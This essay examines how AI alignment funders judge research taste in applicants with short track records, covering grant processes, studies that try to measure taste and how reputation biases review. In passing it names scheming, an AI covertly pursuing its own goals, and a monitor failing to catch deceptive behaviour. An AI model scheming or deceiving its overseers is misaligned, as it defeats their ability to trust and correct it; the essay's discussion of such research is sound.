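# Judging research taste in alignment researchers with short track records

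## Why funders rely on indirect signals

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, including future systems that may be more capable than the people supervising them. Some of the work is experimental, such as looking inside neural networks to learn how they compute their answers (interpretability) or testing whether a model will deceive its overseers. Other work is closer to mathematics or philosophy. AI companies employ many alignment researchers, and philanthropists fund much of the research done elsewhere, including the first months of work by people new to the field.

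Funders considering an alignment researcher with a short track record want to know whether the person has research taste, the ability to choose promising problems, scope them well and set priorities without constant guidance. Nobody can observe research taste directly, and an applicant with one paper or none has produced little evidence of it. So funders rely on signals, which are things they can observe about a person and use as a proxy for taste.

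### Who pays, and for what

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient Giving, expected it to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants in 2026 (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). Individuals with short records mostly apply through a smaller programme, described in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. It funds graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration. One sample applicant is a recent physics PhD who wants six months to work through a machine learning curriculum and try some interpretability projects. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, with a CV, a budget and any academic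 transcripts. Staff sometimes also hold a brief video interview or consult outside advisors.

For years the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the well-known place for an individual to ask for a small grant without an introduction. EA Funds, its parent organisation, reports more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each. The managers closed the fund in August 2026 because they wanted to spend their time on other work. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* adds that grants to individuals and other unusual recipients had caused legal trouble out of proportion to their size. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes the successor, which typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 to individuals and new projects. The successor has a new team and no record yet, and Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* postpones evaluating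 it until there are grants to review, probably in early 2027.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and planned to give $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round. It mostly supports organisations, and a non-profit project needs charity status or a host that has it. A newer platform accepts individuals directly. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the platform's participating funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Regrantors receive a budget from someone else and give it away on their own judgment. On the regranting site Manifund, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had reserved his budget for individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own.

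Governments have also begun to fund alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads a £27 million alignment grant programme with partners including OpenAI. The programme drew more than 800 applications and has announced a first group of 60 grantees.

### Why the records are short

Many people in the field arrived recently. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time workers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, so at least about half of the 2025 workforce had joined within about three years. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who commented on Muehlhauser's post thought these counts were too low because they miss academics and some company staff. This objection concerns the totals more than the growth.

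Applicants are even newer, and there are many of them. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023).

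Many applicants have a track record, but in another field. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer working on cloud automation at Microsoft when Coefficient Giving paid for her move into AI safety. She later co-authored StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how well models resist prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. Her cloud work seems to offer little evidence of which safety problems she would pick. Bryce Cai, another recipient, planned to spend his grant on introductory projects in interpretability and related subjects. He then took an internship at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and built a test of how well AI agents can use protein-design software. Coefficient Giving chose these two as success stories, so their cases don't show how often such grants succeed. Still, Cai's plan was a poor guide to what he ended up doing, so a funder could not have relied on it alone to judge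 him.

Alignment funders mostly can't make up for thin records by waiting to see whose work proved useful, as funders in many other fields could. The research aims to lower the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened, partly from systems that nobody has built yet. If the catastrophe never comes, it will be very hard to tell which papers helped, and if it does come, the information will come too late to use. In a description of itself that the listing site Granted AI reproduces, the Long-Term Future Fund says that organisations can check proxy measures, such as whether their researchers are making progress on relevant questions, but that there is "no robust way of knowing" whether success on those measures improves the long-term future. Funders are left with the opinions of other researchers, who are often the same people who write the references.

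### How a fund reaches a decision

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund's team and is still making grants. *Our grantmaking process* describes how ARM Fund assesses applications. One manager, the principal investigator, weighs each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5. The other managers can then read the application and assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers then check legal and similar matters, and almost every approved application passes.

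The Long-Term Future Fund used much the same process, which its managers described in more detail. They first rejected about 40% of applications as out of scope or clearly too weak. For each of the rest, one manager read the application closely and often interviewed the applicant or sent questions. The manager might also read the applicant's earlier work, contact referees or consult an outside expert. That manager then wrote a short summary and voted, and the other managers voted afterward.

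Averaging scores gives one enthusiast considerable influence over a funding decision. If the investigator gives +5 and three colleagues give +2, the average is 2.75, which may be enough for a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers wanted a similar effect. They gave extra weight to one manager's strong excitement and made many grants that at least one of them would have rejected. But under the ARM Fund's procedure, colleagues can read the investigator's assessment before they score, so the four scores are not independent. If the investigator's confidence rests on a phone call with one referee, that call can influence every score.

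Managers also have little time. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers estimated in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023) that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. Given Bergal's 878 applications and a working year of 1,800 hours, that is about three hours per application. Early rejections would have freed some time for the stronger candidates, and fundraising would have taken some away. In three hours, a manager can read a CV, skim a paper and make a call or two, but can't form an independent view of an unfamiliar research problem.

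Grantmakers with deep expertise are also scarce. Zhang wanted the fund's next chair to know alignment deeply, and worried about "mediocre scientists" or non-technical people setting research agendas by default. The lead manager who announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure wrote that grantmakers rarely have deep models of any area without many years of prior experience, so they struggle to back promising ideas that others overlook or look down on. Grantmakers without such models have good reason to rely on other people's opinions of an applicant.

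On Lightcone Commons, funders can judge evaluators instead of projects. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders rank the evaluators. Habryka suggests that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator may need only two or three hours, one who has to get to know the evaluators should allow about ten, and one who wants to judge the applications personally should allow about fifty. A screening team reads every application, but evaluators don't have to.

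As for what the managers look for, the ARM Fund names a theory of change, meaning a concrete account of how the work would reduce AI risk, and a track record of valuable work, preferably in a related area. Neither is a strict requirement. The fund will back a vaguer case if the project seems good enough, and it is "very open" to people with no experience in AI safety, provided they show "other signals indicating that they may do great work in the field." It does not list those signals. Other funders and commentators name a few:

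- *What's wrong with grantmaking* quotes a set of questions about the applicant's competence, references and endorsements from past colleagues.
- Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* accepts career changes and exploratory work "justified by prior accomplishments".
- Coefficient Giving wants evidence that applicants have thought critically, and in reasonable detail, about how their career plans would help.

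Of these signals, an applicant's theory of change comes closest to showing how they choose problems. But a well-read applicant can put one together from what funders and prominent researchers have already published.

### Whether to fund people for talent alone

Grantmakers disagree about how much an applicant's project should matter. In a public exchange with a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, one critic proposed funding anyone above a certain bar of talent. The critic argued that a funder who judges projects turns down ideas that make sense to the applicant but not to the funder. Applicants then learn to propose what gets money, and the field drifts towards a single outlook. The critic also doubted that anyone can reliably judge projects in advance, since academic reviewers see finished work and still miss some of the best of it. As evidence, the critic pointed to a list of 34 cases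 in which reviewers had rejected work that later won a Nobel Prize.

The manager agreed up to a point. The fund weighed talent heavily, and sometimes paid for work it found less exciting to support a promising person's career. But the manager opposed using talent as the only test, because a grant also affects the field around the grantee. The manager argued that weak work lowers the quality of a young field, attracts more weak work, and drives away able newcomers who find the field amateurish. The manager's example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, which has attracted little money and much scientific scepticism. The critic replied that people mostly forget weak work.

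The mechanism the manager described is plausible, but cryonics is poor evidence for it. Nobody has revived a frozen patient, and that alone could explain the scepticism. The manager also conceded that most weak grants would not cripple a field.

In a separate exchange, two alignment researchers disagreed about what the results of early-career grants show. One, who had received early-career support and was grateful for it, compared funders to a gambler learning which slot machines pay. This researcher said funders had made many grants for retraining and for continuing projects after MATS, but no field-changing research had come of them yet, and took this as a small reason to raise the bar. The other thought funders had hardly tried, and that a proper attempt would support a person for at least two years, require few outputs, and let experienced alignment researchers judge how the person's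 thinking developed. The exchange is weak evidence, because the first researcher admitted to having no statistics on the grants and the second to knowing little about how funders decide in private.

Some funders would rather narrow the applicant's choice of problem. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) reported that funders of independent researchers already saw plenty of talented applicants and wanted more proposals within a few established directions. *And how do we fix it?* goes further by proposing that funders publish detailed projects and people apply to carry them out. Coefficient Giving has moved partway towards this. Muehlhauser describes staff identifying a gap in the field and then recruiting a founder to fill it, and says that Coefficient Giving closed one open call for proposals to free time for such work. EA Funds takes the opposite approach, keeping applications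 open in the hope of finding "projects nobody thought to ask for."

When the funder picks the problem, the funder's research taste matters more and the applicant's matters less. That may suit a new organisation with a defined job, but it suits someone doing six months of independent study much less well, because that person will be choosing problems every week whatever the proposal said. How much funders should worry about weak work from grants of this kind depends on how many people with poor taste get through, which in turn depends on how good the signals are.

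### The signals, and what they might track

Mentor endorsements and references come from people who have supervised the applicant or worked alongside them, and fellowships such as MATS, where participants spend 12 weeks under a mentor, produce many of them. Machine learning publications show that a person has helped take a project far enough to pass peer review at a journal or conference. Forum reputation comes from writing on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where other users' votes add up to a score called karma. Timed tests give applicants a fixed task and a limited period. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a coding test and a research taste test, each about an hour and a half long. In trial projects, applicants do real or realistic research. For example, Nanda asks applicants in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* to investigate an interpretability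 question, and says he values, among other things, "choosing interesting problems and making good decisions".

A person might do well on any of these signals because of good problem choice (the part of research taste that concerns which question to work on) or because of social visibility (how well known they are to those who fund, mentor and hire, whatever the quality of their work). EA Funds warns that donors who give on their own tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, which is often what needs the money least. A grantmaker who has three hours and sees a familiar name among the referees could make the same mistake. It therefore matters how far each signal tracks problem choice and how far it tracks social visibility.

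## What research taste is and whether it can be measured

Definitions of research taste differ mainly in how much of a project they cover. *Research Taste*, an Alignment Forum reference page by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It used the broader definition already given, which adds scoping and setting priorities, and called taste perhaps the most essential skill to cultivate and the most elusive. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes designing experiments and interpreting their results.

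A person can be good at some of these decisions and bad at others. A researcher might pick an important question and then spend four months on experiments that could never have answered it, or run informative experiments on a question nobody needs answered. Most attempts to measure taste start after somebody has already chosen the question, so they provide little evidence about problem choice, which a funder of independent work has to leave to the applicant.

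### Things that look like taste

Skill in execution is the easiest to mistake for taste. A fellow might join a mentor's project, get the code working in two weeks and finish with a clean paper, after the mentor picked the question and talked the fellow out of two bad detours. The paper would be good evidence that the fellow can carry out research, but almost no evidence of what the fellow would do alone. MATS Research's interviewees said that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from people who execute well only under close supervision. Poor execution can also hide good taste. If an applicant picks an excellent question but gets a null result because of a bug in the training code, they may look like someone who chose badly.

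Some people choose research problems well but struggle to explain their choices. For example, one applicant might keep returning to odd patterns inside a model and be able to say only that they look wrong, while another can write a persuasive theory of change for any project. If the odd patterns keep leading to useful findings, the first applicant has better taste, but a 250-word proposal will favour the second. Explanations are still useful because they give a reader something to check.

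Agreement with the evaluator's own views is harder to separate from taste, because evaluators have little else to compare an applicant with. Suppose a funder who believes that interpretability will never work on very capable systems rejects an interpretability proposal as a sign of poor taste, and four years later several groups are building on the technique. Declining may have been reasonable given what anyone knew at the time, but the funder was still wrong about the applicant. Another applicant, who has read everything the funder has written and proposes a project to match, will seem to have excellent taste, even though the funder has mostly learned that this applicant reads carefully.

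Luck also affects results, and it matters most when the record is short. Suppose that 20% of applicants have good taste, that people with good taste produce a fruitful project 30% of the time, and that everyone else does so 15% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they assume that taste makes a fairly large difference. One fruitful project would then raise an applicant's chance of having good taste from 20% to 33%, and one failed project would lower it to 17%. Three fruitful projects out of three would raise it to 67%, but few people applying for a first grant have attempted three projects.

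### Yardsticks for problem choice

To check whether a signal reflects taste, an evaluator needs later evidence of whether a person's choices were good. One candidate is adoption, meaning other researchers take up the problem or build on the result. In alignment, a handful of funders and mentors strongly influence what people work on, so adoption may reflect their preferences or the researcher's social visibility. Companies may also adopt a technique because it makes a product more obedient, whether or not it would work on a system more capable than its overseers. And work aimed at future systems may have no users for years.

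Citations share these weaknesses. When Mahajan and colleagues (2025) tested AI models' research taste in *TastyBench*, they used how quickly a paper gathers citations as their measure of taste, but said they suspected it was a flawed proxy.

Expert opinion in hindsight is more flexible, because an expert can give credit for a useful failure and discount a lucky success. But after three years, an expert can tell only whether a line of work became popular and whether its early results held up, not whether it made a catastrophe less likely. The available experts also tend to be people whose own choices shaped the field.

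Whether an experiment succeeds is the quickest and most objective measure of research taste, but anyone can succeed by testing things that are nearly certain to work. Some of the most useful alignment results also count as failures by this measure. If a researcher hopes to show that a monitor catches deceptive behaviour and finds that it doesn't, anyone who planned to rely on the monitor needs to know. A technique can also succeed on today's models and fail on the later ones it was meant for.

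### Predicting which idea will work

The most direct test of human experts measured how well they could predict which research ideas succeed in experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and recorded which idea in each pair had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They asked 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with text) to predict the winner from descriptions that left out the results. The 45 pairs covered five topics, including alignment, and five researchers were assigned to each topic. The researchers had written an average of about 19 papers each, and 68% had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

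The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what chance would produce. Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shared intuition. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people voting at random would agree with their majority about 69% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also reported 60.0% accuracy for the best researcher on each topic, but they chose the best researchers using answers to the same pairs. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would average about 69% correct, so the 60.0% is not evidence that even the best of the 25 researchers could do this task.

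Experts may still have some foresight. With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the majority vote runs from about 35% to 63%, so the test could have missed a modest skill. Wen and colleagues also deliberately chose challenging pairs. Every idea had appeared in a conference paper, either as the new method or as something to compare it with, so the test left out the hopeless ideas that an experienced researcher would quickly discard. Much of the practical value of taste may lie in discarding such ideas.

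However, a language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs picked the winner in 29 of the same 45 cases, and in 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached about the same accuracy with a much smaller model and a different dataset. So the descriptions held usable information that the researchers mostly missed. One likely reason, Wen and colleagues found, is that people often favored mathematically complex ideas that worked worse. A grantmaker skimming an unfamiliar proposal could easily make the same mistake.

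### Choosing experiments

Picking between two finished ideas is only a small part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a longer part of the process, in which a researcher receives a fixed problem and decides which experiments to run, one after another. They kept the eight tasks they used private but published a similar one. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on the selection to predict unseen text as well as possible.

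The person or AI system under test only describes experiments, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports back. This is meant to keep coding skill out of the measure. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one high-end graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the tested researcher needs to reach it. Someone who needs 20 hours when the baseline needed 40 has a multiplier of 2.

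Twenty-four human experts provided the baseline. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt on each was used. The best AI system scored 2.3 against this baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The differences among the experts are more useful for judging people. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a large variance in human performance, so the tasks may well separate stronger from weaker experimenters. In the strongest attempts among the transcripts they reviewed, the experts measured early on how much results varied between repeat runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. An evaluator can look for this habit in an applicant's work even if they disagree with the applicant's views.

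The design did not fully separate taste from skill in explaining. An automated monitor sent back experiment descriptions that were too vague to carry out. It rejected between five and six proposals per run in the best human attempts, and about three quarters of its rejections of human proposals overall were for vagueness. Rejected proposals used no computing time, so the effect on scores was probably small.

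The larger limitation is that every task supplies the problem and a score that tracks progress. Jaffe and Sherburn state that they do not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. When they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of the two AI models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Alignment researchers rarely have a scoring rule, so a strong result on tasks like these may overstate how well a person would do in alignment.

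In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let the proposers choose their own questions, but the proposers were all AI models and the study has no human comparison. Six models read seven recent NLP papers and proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five, 415 in all. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for the result and estimated the probability of passing it. It then ranked the five by how much they deserved pursuing. Other AI agents attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results. Funders almost never get this kind of evidence because they don't see what rejected applicants would have found with the money.

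The proposers ranked their own ideas only a little better than chance. In 38% of sets, their first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

Their forecasts were somewhat better. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed the threshold, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The proposers scored 0.192, against 0.240 for always forecasting the typical success rate. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written plans, did about as well, so the proposers' extra reading gave them no measurable advantage.

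Kanke's data also show that success can be a poor measure of research taste. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, while a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive. In one case, four proposers tested the same idea, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, but the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. An evaluator who counted successes would therefore have penalised the proposer with the strictest test. The proposers also tended to prefer safer options, since their first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%.

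A proposer model's ranking agreed more with rankings by models from the same company than with those by models from other companies. This is only weak evidence about people, but a funder and an applicant who learned alignment in the same office might agree for a similar reason.

### Anticipating what a field will study

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a measure close to adoption. They had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available at the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, none of which was alignment. They then checked how closely the proposals matched the papers that researchers in those areas released between January and August 2026.

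Their main score splits each idea into parts, including its problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A part of a 2026 paper counts as matched if one of the most similar proposals shares it. Rarer matches count for more, because each part is weighted by −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. In machine learning systems, one of the four areas, 28% of papers shared a problem with another paper and only 4% shared an approach, so the problem has a weight of about 1.8 and the approach about 4.6. Although the score is meant to capture research taste, there it gives an agent over twice as much credit for anticipating the approach as for anticipating the problem.

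The AI agents reached about 18% of the level at which human papers matched one another. Zhong and colleagues note that this measures agreement with what a community chose to do, and that a weak paper counts as much as a strong one. They also ran a blind review in which eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers. The results show that high agreement can accompany low quality. The AI model that matched the most human ideas received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, compared with averages of 38.5 for AI proposals and 49.5 for human papers. Human papers with no counterpart among the AI proposals were rated about the same (49.0) as those with one (50.0).

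Among AI proposals, those with no human counterpart scored lower on expected success than the rest (46.6 against 54.2). Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions more than overlooked opportunities. That may be right for AI proposals, but unmatched human papers did well, so it would be a mistake to hold an unmatched proposal against a human applicant.

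In the review, AI proposals trailed the human papers by only 4 points on presentation but by 20 on expected success. An applicant can now get a well-presented proposal from an AI system in minutes, so good presentation is weaker evidence of the applicant's judgment than it used to be.

### Judging safety proposals

None of these studies had people judge whether a problem matters for AI safety. The closest attempt is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written proposals for empirical safety projects from 1 to 5. Their instructions were to consider what matters in each subfield and to favour research that would help the arrival of very powerful AI go well. There were no outcomes to check the scores against, so Baig and colleagues measured whether other researchers agreed with them.

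Researchers mostly agreed at rates close to chance. When two researchers working alone each preferred one of two proposals, they chose the same one 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues compared each revised preference with those of a different pair of researchers, so partners could not raise the agreement rate by persuading each other. Overall agreement after discussion was 49%. It was clearly above chance only where a researcher reported strong confidence, at 68% of 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments with a large gap in scores, which left 92 pairs of proposals with an estimated agreement of 77%. A single researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of those pairs.

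Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 23% of cases the researchers expected different things to be true, for example about whether a technique would carry over to new settings. In another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. More careful reading would not remove these disagreements. But in 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one did not know the relevant earlier work. Any of these last three problems could lead a grantmaker to conclude mistakenly that an applicant has poor taste.

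Agreement could be higher on real applicants. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* estimated that reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The proposals were also fairly similar in quality. Only 14% of the scores were a 4 or a 5, so the researchers were mostly choosing between middling options, and human applicants may differ much more. But a grantmaker with about three hours for a whole application, including the budget and references, may not spend much more than ten minutes on whether the problem is a good one.

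### What a funder could test

Predicting outcomes is the easiest part of taste to test in a person. A funder could show applicants pairs of ideas with known results and count the correct answers, without the funder's own opinions affecting the score. But the funder would need about 150 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing. That would take about 23 hours at the pace of Wen and colleagues' researchers. A shorter test could pick out only people with a much larger advantage than any their study found.

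A funder could also watch applicants choose experiments, but this is expensive in Jaffe and Sherburn's format. An average expert run cost $9,123, mostly for the expert's time, and the median expert worked 67 hours. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was roughly $42,000, so one run would have cost more than a fifth of that, and its result could still depend heavily on luck. MATS has tried a much cheaper exercise, in which applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction (*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*).

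There is no answer key for how important a problem is, so a funder can only ask several people. The results from Baig and colleagues suggest that a funder can do this better by collecting scores before anyone talks, asking how confident each person is, and comparing the conclusions with those of someone outside the conversation. The ARM Fund's managers lose some independence because they can read the lead investigator's assessment before giving their own scores. But even independent judges can agree and be wrong, and an applicant who is right about a problem that most of the field underrates will score badly with all of them.

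It would help to score separately whether the applicant's experiments would answer the question and whether the answer matters. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers did something similar, giving one score to the research question and its intended result and another to the approach. An evaluator who thinks a question is unimportant can still recognise a well-chosen experiment, and can check within weeks whether the applicant learned anything from it.

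## How to tell whether a signal tracks taste or visibility

A funder can test a signal by comparing it with what later happens to applicants. The easiest outcome to record is whether they were accepted, since every fund and fellowship keeps a list of the people it accepted. But this outcome is misleading, because the selectors may have used the signal to decide whom to accept.

### Being chosen and doing well

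Suppose a fund asks every applicant for a letter from an established researcher and mostly funds the people with glowing letters. A year later, someone checks the records and finds that the letters predicted very well who got a grant. This test is circular because the fund used the letters to choose whom to fund. If it had chosen by handwriting, handwriting would have predicted grants just as well. The result doesn't show whether the people with good letters did better research.

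The circularity can be harder to see when a reviewer never opens the letter but may have heard the same praise from the same researcher in conversation. In MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got into three cohorts but not how mentors later rated those admitted. Reviewers had probably seen the scores.

How well people do afterwards is a better outcome to measure, but selection affects it too. A grant pays for six months of research time, so funded applicants will usually publish more than rejected ones even if the managers chose at random. The person judging the work may also have made the selection, as when a mentor picks a fellow and later rates them.

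### A simple model

A small model helps to show how much visibility can matter. Suppose that a signal is a mixture of three things:

signal = *a* × taste + *b* × visibility + noise

Each quantity is measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, and taste, visibility and noise are unrelated to one another. The weight *a* is then the signal's correlation with taste, and *b* is its correlation with visibility.

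A signal with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.8 might describe how often an applicant's name comes up when funders talk. The top tenth of applicants on this signal score an average of 1.75 standard deviations above its mean. Multiplying 1.75 by each weight gives their average taste, about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, and their average visibility, about 1.4 above. About 56% of them are also in the top tenth for visibility, and about 22% are in the top tenth for taste.

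A funder who used this signal would do better than the 10% expected from picking at random. They would probably remember several successes and come to trust the signal, even though 78% of the applicants with the best taste would miss the cut.

The model also implies that funders should discount a strong signal when the applicant is well known. Suppose two applicants both score 1.75. The one with average visibility has an expected taste about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The other, whose visibility is two standard deviations above average, has an expected taste only about 0.1 standard deviations above the mean, because visibility accounts for nearly all of the score. Measuring visibility perfectly and subtracting it would raise the signal's correlation with taste from 0.3 to 0.5. Funders can't do that, but they can at least ask how a referee came to know the applicant.

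Taste and visibility are probably related, because people notice good work and newcomers who spend time around good researchers may develop better taste. If the two had a correlation of 0.3 and the weights stayed the same, the signal's correlation with taste would rise to 0.54. Visibility would account for 0.24 of that, so a funder could get part of the benefit just by counting the people the applicant knows.

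Applicants can also work on their visibility. MATS advises them to "Make Your Skills Visible" by publishing blog posts and sharing findings, partly to "cultivate strong references". This is sensible advice, and public work gives evaluators something to read. But if one applicant follows the advice and another doesn't, that may explain some of the difference between their references.

The same model shows why being chosen is a poor test of a signal. Suppose being chosen correlates at 0.3 with taste and 0.6 with visibility. The signal above would then correlate at 0.57 with being chosen (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6). A signal with the same weight on visibility but no relation to taste would still reach 0.48. With a few hundred applicants, an evaluator could easily fail to tell the two signals apart.

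### Changing the name

One way to gauge how much a judgment depends on visibility is to ask whether it would change if the same work carried an unknown name. A grantmaker who likes a proposal from a famous researcher's intern can imagine receiving the same two pages from a stranger in a city with no AI safety group. If the proposal then seems less exciting, some of the excitement was about the name. But people may not predict their own reactions well, so it is safer to score the proposal with the name hidden and only then look at who wrote it.

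In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) varied which author's name reviewers saw on a finance paper. Two of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written the paper together. Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The cleanest comparison is among the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author and who then received a manuscript showing only Smith's name, only Inoua's name, or no name.

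| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers also rated whether the subject was worth investigating, which is close to a judgment of problem choice. They gave higher ratings when the paper carried Smith's name than when it carried Inoua's name or no name. Compared with no name, Inoua's name made no clear difference to this rating, but it lowered ratings of whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions.

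Researchers were also more likely to agree to review the paper when the invitation named a famous author. Among those who replied, 39% agreed when the email named Smith, 31% when it named nobody, and 29% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed after seeing Inoua's name were more lenient than other reviewers, which offset part of the penalty.

The reviewers may have been reasonable to give more credit to an author who had often been right before, if they couldn't tell whether the analysis was right. But a funder who combines such a review with the applicant's reputation counts the reputation twice. Most applicants for a first grant have no long record, so the credit is more likely to rest on the reputation of a mentor or host laboratory.

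Huber and colleagues tested only one paper and one pair of names, which differed enormously in fame. Some reviewers may also have reacted to the apparent national origin of the names. Two newcomers to alignment will differ much less in fame, so the effect on a typical grant decision is probably smaller. Computer science is closer to alignment, and *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 of its leading conferences. First-time authors at a conference were under-represented where referees could see authors' names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. Conferences choose their own review policy, so other differences between them could explain some of the gap.

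Swapping names can reveal the influence of visibility, but a judgment that stays the same after the swap may still be wrong. Wen and colleagues had researchers judge written descriptions of ideas, and the researchers did no better than chance. The method also works badly for references, because a reader needs to know who is giving the praise to decide how much weight to give it.

### Testing a signal only on people who got in

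Funders and fellowships usually know how the people they accepted turned out but little about the rest. This gap makes a useful signal look weaker than it is, as a dispute about a student fellowship at Yale illustrates.

Yale EA, an effective altruism student group, interviewed applicants to its fellowship and scored them from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Roughly the top 15 joined each time. The organisers later ranked the fellows by how involved they became, from dropping out to becoming president of the group. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports rank correlations between scores and involvement of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07 in four cohorts, on a scale from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). The organisers decided to stop selecting on the scores and accept everyone above a basic bar. Involvement in a student group is very different from research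 taste, but funders who check their own scores will face the same problem in interpreting the results.

Several readers objected that the organisers had looked only at people with high scores. One pointed out that height barely predicts pay among professional basketball players, yet teams are right to recruit tall people. This problem is called range restriction. Once selection has removed most of the variation in a signal, the remaining differences are small and other influences outweigh them.

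There is a standard correction, which R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives as:

*R* = (*r* × *S*/*s*) / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *S*²/*s*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among the people who got in, and *R* is the estimated correlation among all applicants. *S* is the standard deviation of the signal among all applicants, and *s* is its standard deviation among those who got in.

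Suppose a fellowship admits the top tenth of applicants on some signal, and its correlation with performance among the fellows is 0.20. If the signal follows a bell curve, its standard deviation among the fellows is about 41% of its value among all applicants, so *S*/*s* is about 2.4. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.44 among all applicants, which means a signal that looked nearly useless among the fellows would be fairly good at sorting the whole pool.

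Le and Schmidt (2006) note that this correction is appropriate when the signal alone decided who got in. Funders rarely select that way, so the corrected figure is usually only a rough guide. The correction also leaves a correlation of zero unchanged, and it scales up the margin of error along with the estimate, so it can't make an estimate based on 50 fellows more precise.

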